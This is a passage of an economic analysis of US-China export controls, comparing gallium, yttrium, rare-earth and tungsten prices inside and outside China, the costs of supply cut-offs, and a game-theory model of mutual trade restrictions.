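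On 9 November 2026 China extended the pause on the October rules by two months. A week later the United States restricted rented chips, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures "if the US persists", according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. But on 24 November the ministry also extended the pause on the ban.

### Prices inside and outside China

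Traders quote prices for these metals both in China and abroad, so the price gap is easier to observe than it is for smuggled chips. The table shows the price outside China divided by the price inside.

| Metal | Earlier ratio | Later ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium | 1.0–1.1 (June 2023) | about 5 (spring 2026), 12 (November 2026) |
| Yttrium oxide | about 1 (January 2025) | 39 (late 2025), 125–185 (November 2026) |
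| Dysprosium | 6.8 (June 2026) | 16 (September 2026), 20 (November 2026) |
| Terbium | about 5 (spring 2026) | 8 (November 2026) |
| Tungsten | 1.2 (average, September 2021 to June 2025) | 3.7 (October 2026) |

The June 2023 figure compares a Rotterdam price from Fastmarkets, a price-reporting company, with the Chinese price in USGS's *Gallium* (2025). The early yttrium figures are from Jacobs's *The world is running out of yttrium*. The January 2025 ratio assumes that the Chinese price was already close to its later level of $7 a kilogram. The spring figures are from the IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026). For November, the European prices are Bloomberg's, as reported by 王, and the North American yttrium price is from *Can price floors fund rare earth projects beyond China?* (2026). The tungsten ratios are from Canadian Mining Journal's *Western tungsten prices nearly quadruple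 China’s* (2026).

China did not restrict neodymium and praseodymium in 2025, and their prices inside and outside the country are almost the same. Investing News Network's *Rare Earths in 2026* (2026), also the source for the June and September dysprosium prices, reports that in September their oxide cost 2 per cent less outside China than inside. This suggests that the controls, rather than a general problem with rare earths, cause the price gaps for the other rare earths.

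Controls can also make a metal cheaper in China, because what exporters can't sell abroad stays at home. Outside China, gallium cost 9 to 10 times its 2023 price in September and 12 times the Chinese price in November. If the price outside China changed little between those months, gallium had become cheaper in China than it was before the controls. In the contest model, a lower price in China also improves China's odds.

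The gallium gap is still growing more than three years after China introduced export licences, despite the U.S.-China trade truce. Hart and Funaiole (2026), in *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem*, report that China's exports of raw gallium fell by 94 per cent in 2025 and had not recovered by May 2026. Exports of rare-earth magnets recovered much faster, rising from 1,239 tonnes in May 2025, 74 per cent less than a year earlier, to 5,952 tonnes that December.

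American policy has probably widened some of the price gaps between China and other countries. From 1 January 2027 the Pentagon may not buy certain magnets that contain Chinese material, and Investing News Network reports that American buyers were paying extra for heavy rare earths ahead of the deadline. The war in the Middle East also pushed up gallium prices in early 2026. Traders would normally narrow these gaps by buying more in China and selling it abroad, but China's export licences stop them.

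Some price quotes are based on very few sales, but buyers do pay extreme prices. Importers paid 64 times as much for yttrium oxide in September 2026 as a year earlier, according to Japanese customs data.

### A large gap on a small bill

The United States uses about 19 tonnes of gallium a year, including the gallium in radars and phones. At $1,850 a kilogram, the record price that Hart and Funaiole give for April 2026, all of it would cost $35 million. That is about 0.005 per cent of the $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend in 2026.

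Yttrium is a larger expense. China sent America 333 tonnes of yttrium products in the eight months before the April 2025 controls, or about 500 tonnes a year. At November's price of $1,650 a kilogram, 500 tonnes would cost about $820 million, or 0.13 per cent of the four companies' spending. Most of the yttrium would go into engines and turbines, not chipmaking tools.

In the multiplicative model, an input that takes a thousandth of the budget has an influence weight of 0.001 when all the weights add up to 1. Multiplying its price by 185 divides a side's odds by only 1.005. If chips have a weight of ½, a 1 per cent rise in their price would reduce the odds by about as much.

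*Lessons from China's Weaponisation of Critical Minerals* (Kumar and Kotasthane, 2026) finds that international prices for the purest gallium and germanium rose by more than 200 per cent without reducing American industrial use. It concludes that China failed to gain lasting leverage from these two metals. According to Schnebele, American gallium consumption was slightly higher in 2025 than in 2023.

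That result depended on other supplies. American imports of gallium metal more than doubled in 2025, mostly from countries that recover it from factory scrap. Much of that scrap began as Chinese gallium, so recycling can't replace Chinese supply indefinitely. American users held 3.4 tonnes at the end of 2025, enough for about nine weeks.

### When the supply stops

The cost of a metal shortage depends on the value of the product that the manufacturer can't make, however little metal the product contains. Suppose a server costs $500,000, is worth $600,000 to its buyer, and needs $5 worth of a metal at Chinese prices. If the metal's price rises 185-fold, the server costs about $920 more, an increase of less than 0.2 per cent. But if the metal runs out and nothing can replace it, the buyer loses the $100,000 gain. The buyer would therefore pay up to about $100,000 for the missing metal, which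 makes its virtual price about 20,000 times the Chinese one.

The IEA calculates that tripling the price of rare earths would add only 0.1 per cent to the cost of a car. Yet when China's exports of rare-earth magnets collapsed in spring 2025, some carmakers had to cut or stop production. NDTV's *Under Cover Of Trade Truce With Trump, China Expands Economic Pressure Toolkit* (2026) cites analysts who think these shortages helped persuade Trump to negotiate in Busan. So China gained leverage from magnets that it didn't gain from gallium, probably because factories ran short of magnets within weeks.

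Yttrium users may be approaching the same point. Japan imported 18 tonnes of yttrium oxide from China in the first nine months of 2026, down from 887 tonnes a year earlier, and its total imports of the oxide fell by about 70 per cent. In February two North American companies that make yttrium coatings said they had temporarily stopped production. The Japanese memory-chip maker Kioxia said in November that its output was unaffected. Large manufacturers often hold stocks, and their suppliers may hold more, so a shortage can take months to reach the manufacturers.

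The IEA estimates that China's October 2025 rules, if fully applied, would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk. That figure is the value of the goods exposed to a shortage, not the expected losses. Companies with small stocks would use them for their most valuable products first, and some would eventually find substitutes. One optics company told Reuters that it had halved its germanium use in 18 months.

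Stockpiling is cheap compared with a cut-off. The IEA puts the net cost of stockpiling 11 high-risk materials at less than $900 million a year for all countries outside the dominant supplier. But government buying during a shortage makes the shortage worse, so stockpiles are cheapest to build before controls begin.

### When both sides choose a wedge

So far only one side has raised the other's costs. If both can, each has to consider how the other will respond. Each side does best to restrict something that it controls and its rival can't easily replace. America's obvious choice is advanced chips, which also take a large share of China's AI spending. China has no equally expensive input to tax, so its main threat is to stop supplying metals that America can't quickly replace.

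Let the prize be worth 100, the total weight be 1, and the sides start with even odds, so that each has an expected payoff of 25. Suppose each can impose a restriction that divides the other's odds by 1.5, at a cost of 5 in lost exports. These numbers are invented. The payoffs are:

| | China does not restrict | China restricts |
|---|---|---|
| America does not restrict | America 25, China 25 | America 16, China 31 |
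| America restricts | America 31, China 16 | America 20, China 20 |

This game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by restricting, whatever the other does, but if both restrict, the odds are even again and each has lost 5 in exports. Each also does less research for the same money, which is a further loss if AI has uses beyond winning the race.

A truce can hold if the game repeats. A side that breaks it gains 6 in the first round but loses 5 in every later round if the truce never recovers. A side will keep the truce if it values each round at least about 55 per cent as much as the one before. Slow retaliation makes a truce harder to keep, because the side that breaks it keeps its gain for longer.

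The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes a tacit bargain of this kind, in which Washington held back new technology restrictions and China allowed mineral exports. Each side had grounds to accuse the other of breaking it. American officials complained that magnets were arriving too slowly, and the November rule was plainly a new technology restriction.

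China did not immediately retaliate by cutting off minerals, although the simple model suggests it would. The licences still keep most gallium out of America, so restoring the ban might have added little pressure. China may also have wanted to save the threat of a cutoff for the talks on extending the truce, which expires on 10 January. A two-month pause leaves it free to act soon afterwards.

The costs to China also differ from those in the table. China earns very little from gallium exports, so in the short run it loses almost nothing by stopping them. Export controls can still hurt its own companies, though. The Japanese company Mitsui Kinzoku planned to turn Chinese yttrium into coating material and sell it back to China's chip-equipment industry, but in August its president said it had no yttrium to spare for exports to China.

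China's threat to restrict exports may also weaken, though slowly, as other countries build refineries. S&P Global, cited by Kitco, expects gallium capacity outside China to reach only 20 tonnes by the end of 2026, 678 tonnes short of demand there. Announced projects could raise supply to 386 tonnes by 2030, but buyers outside China would still depend on China for 65 per cent of their gallium. Investors hesitate because China could lift its controls and let prices collapse. Some governments therefore guarantee a minimum price, as the Pentagon does for the American rare-earth company MP Materials. China strengthens the case for such guarantees each time it uses its threat.

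### Acting alone or with allies

Alekseev and Lin, who used a model of trade and military rivalry to calculate the best export tax on chips, also estimate how much each country can improve its relative military strength by taxing exports. Acting alone, China can improve the ratio of its military strength to America's by 2.1 per cent, slightly more than the 1.7 per cent that America can achieve alone. If America's allies join its export policy, the American effect becomes three times as large as China's. These estimates assume that the other side doesn't retaliate. They cover taxes on exports in general, so they don't show what would happen if China cut off an indispensable metal.

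America's advantage in this comparison depends on its allies, and China can pressure them one at a time. In January 2026 China began restricting exports of heavy rare earths to Japanese companies. In September Japan urged large American companies to press Washington to negotiate for more supplies. In October the European Union reached its own understanding with China on a "green channel" for rare earths and magnets. An ally that fears losing access to these supplies has a reason to stay out of new American chip controls.
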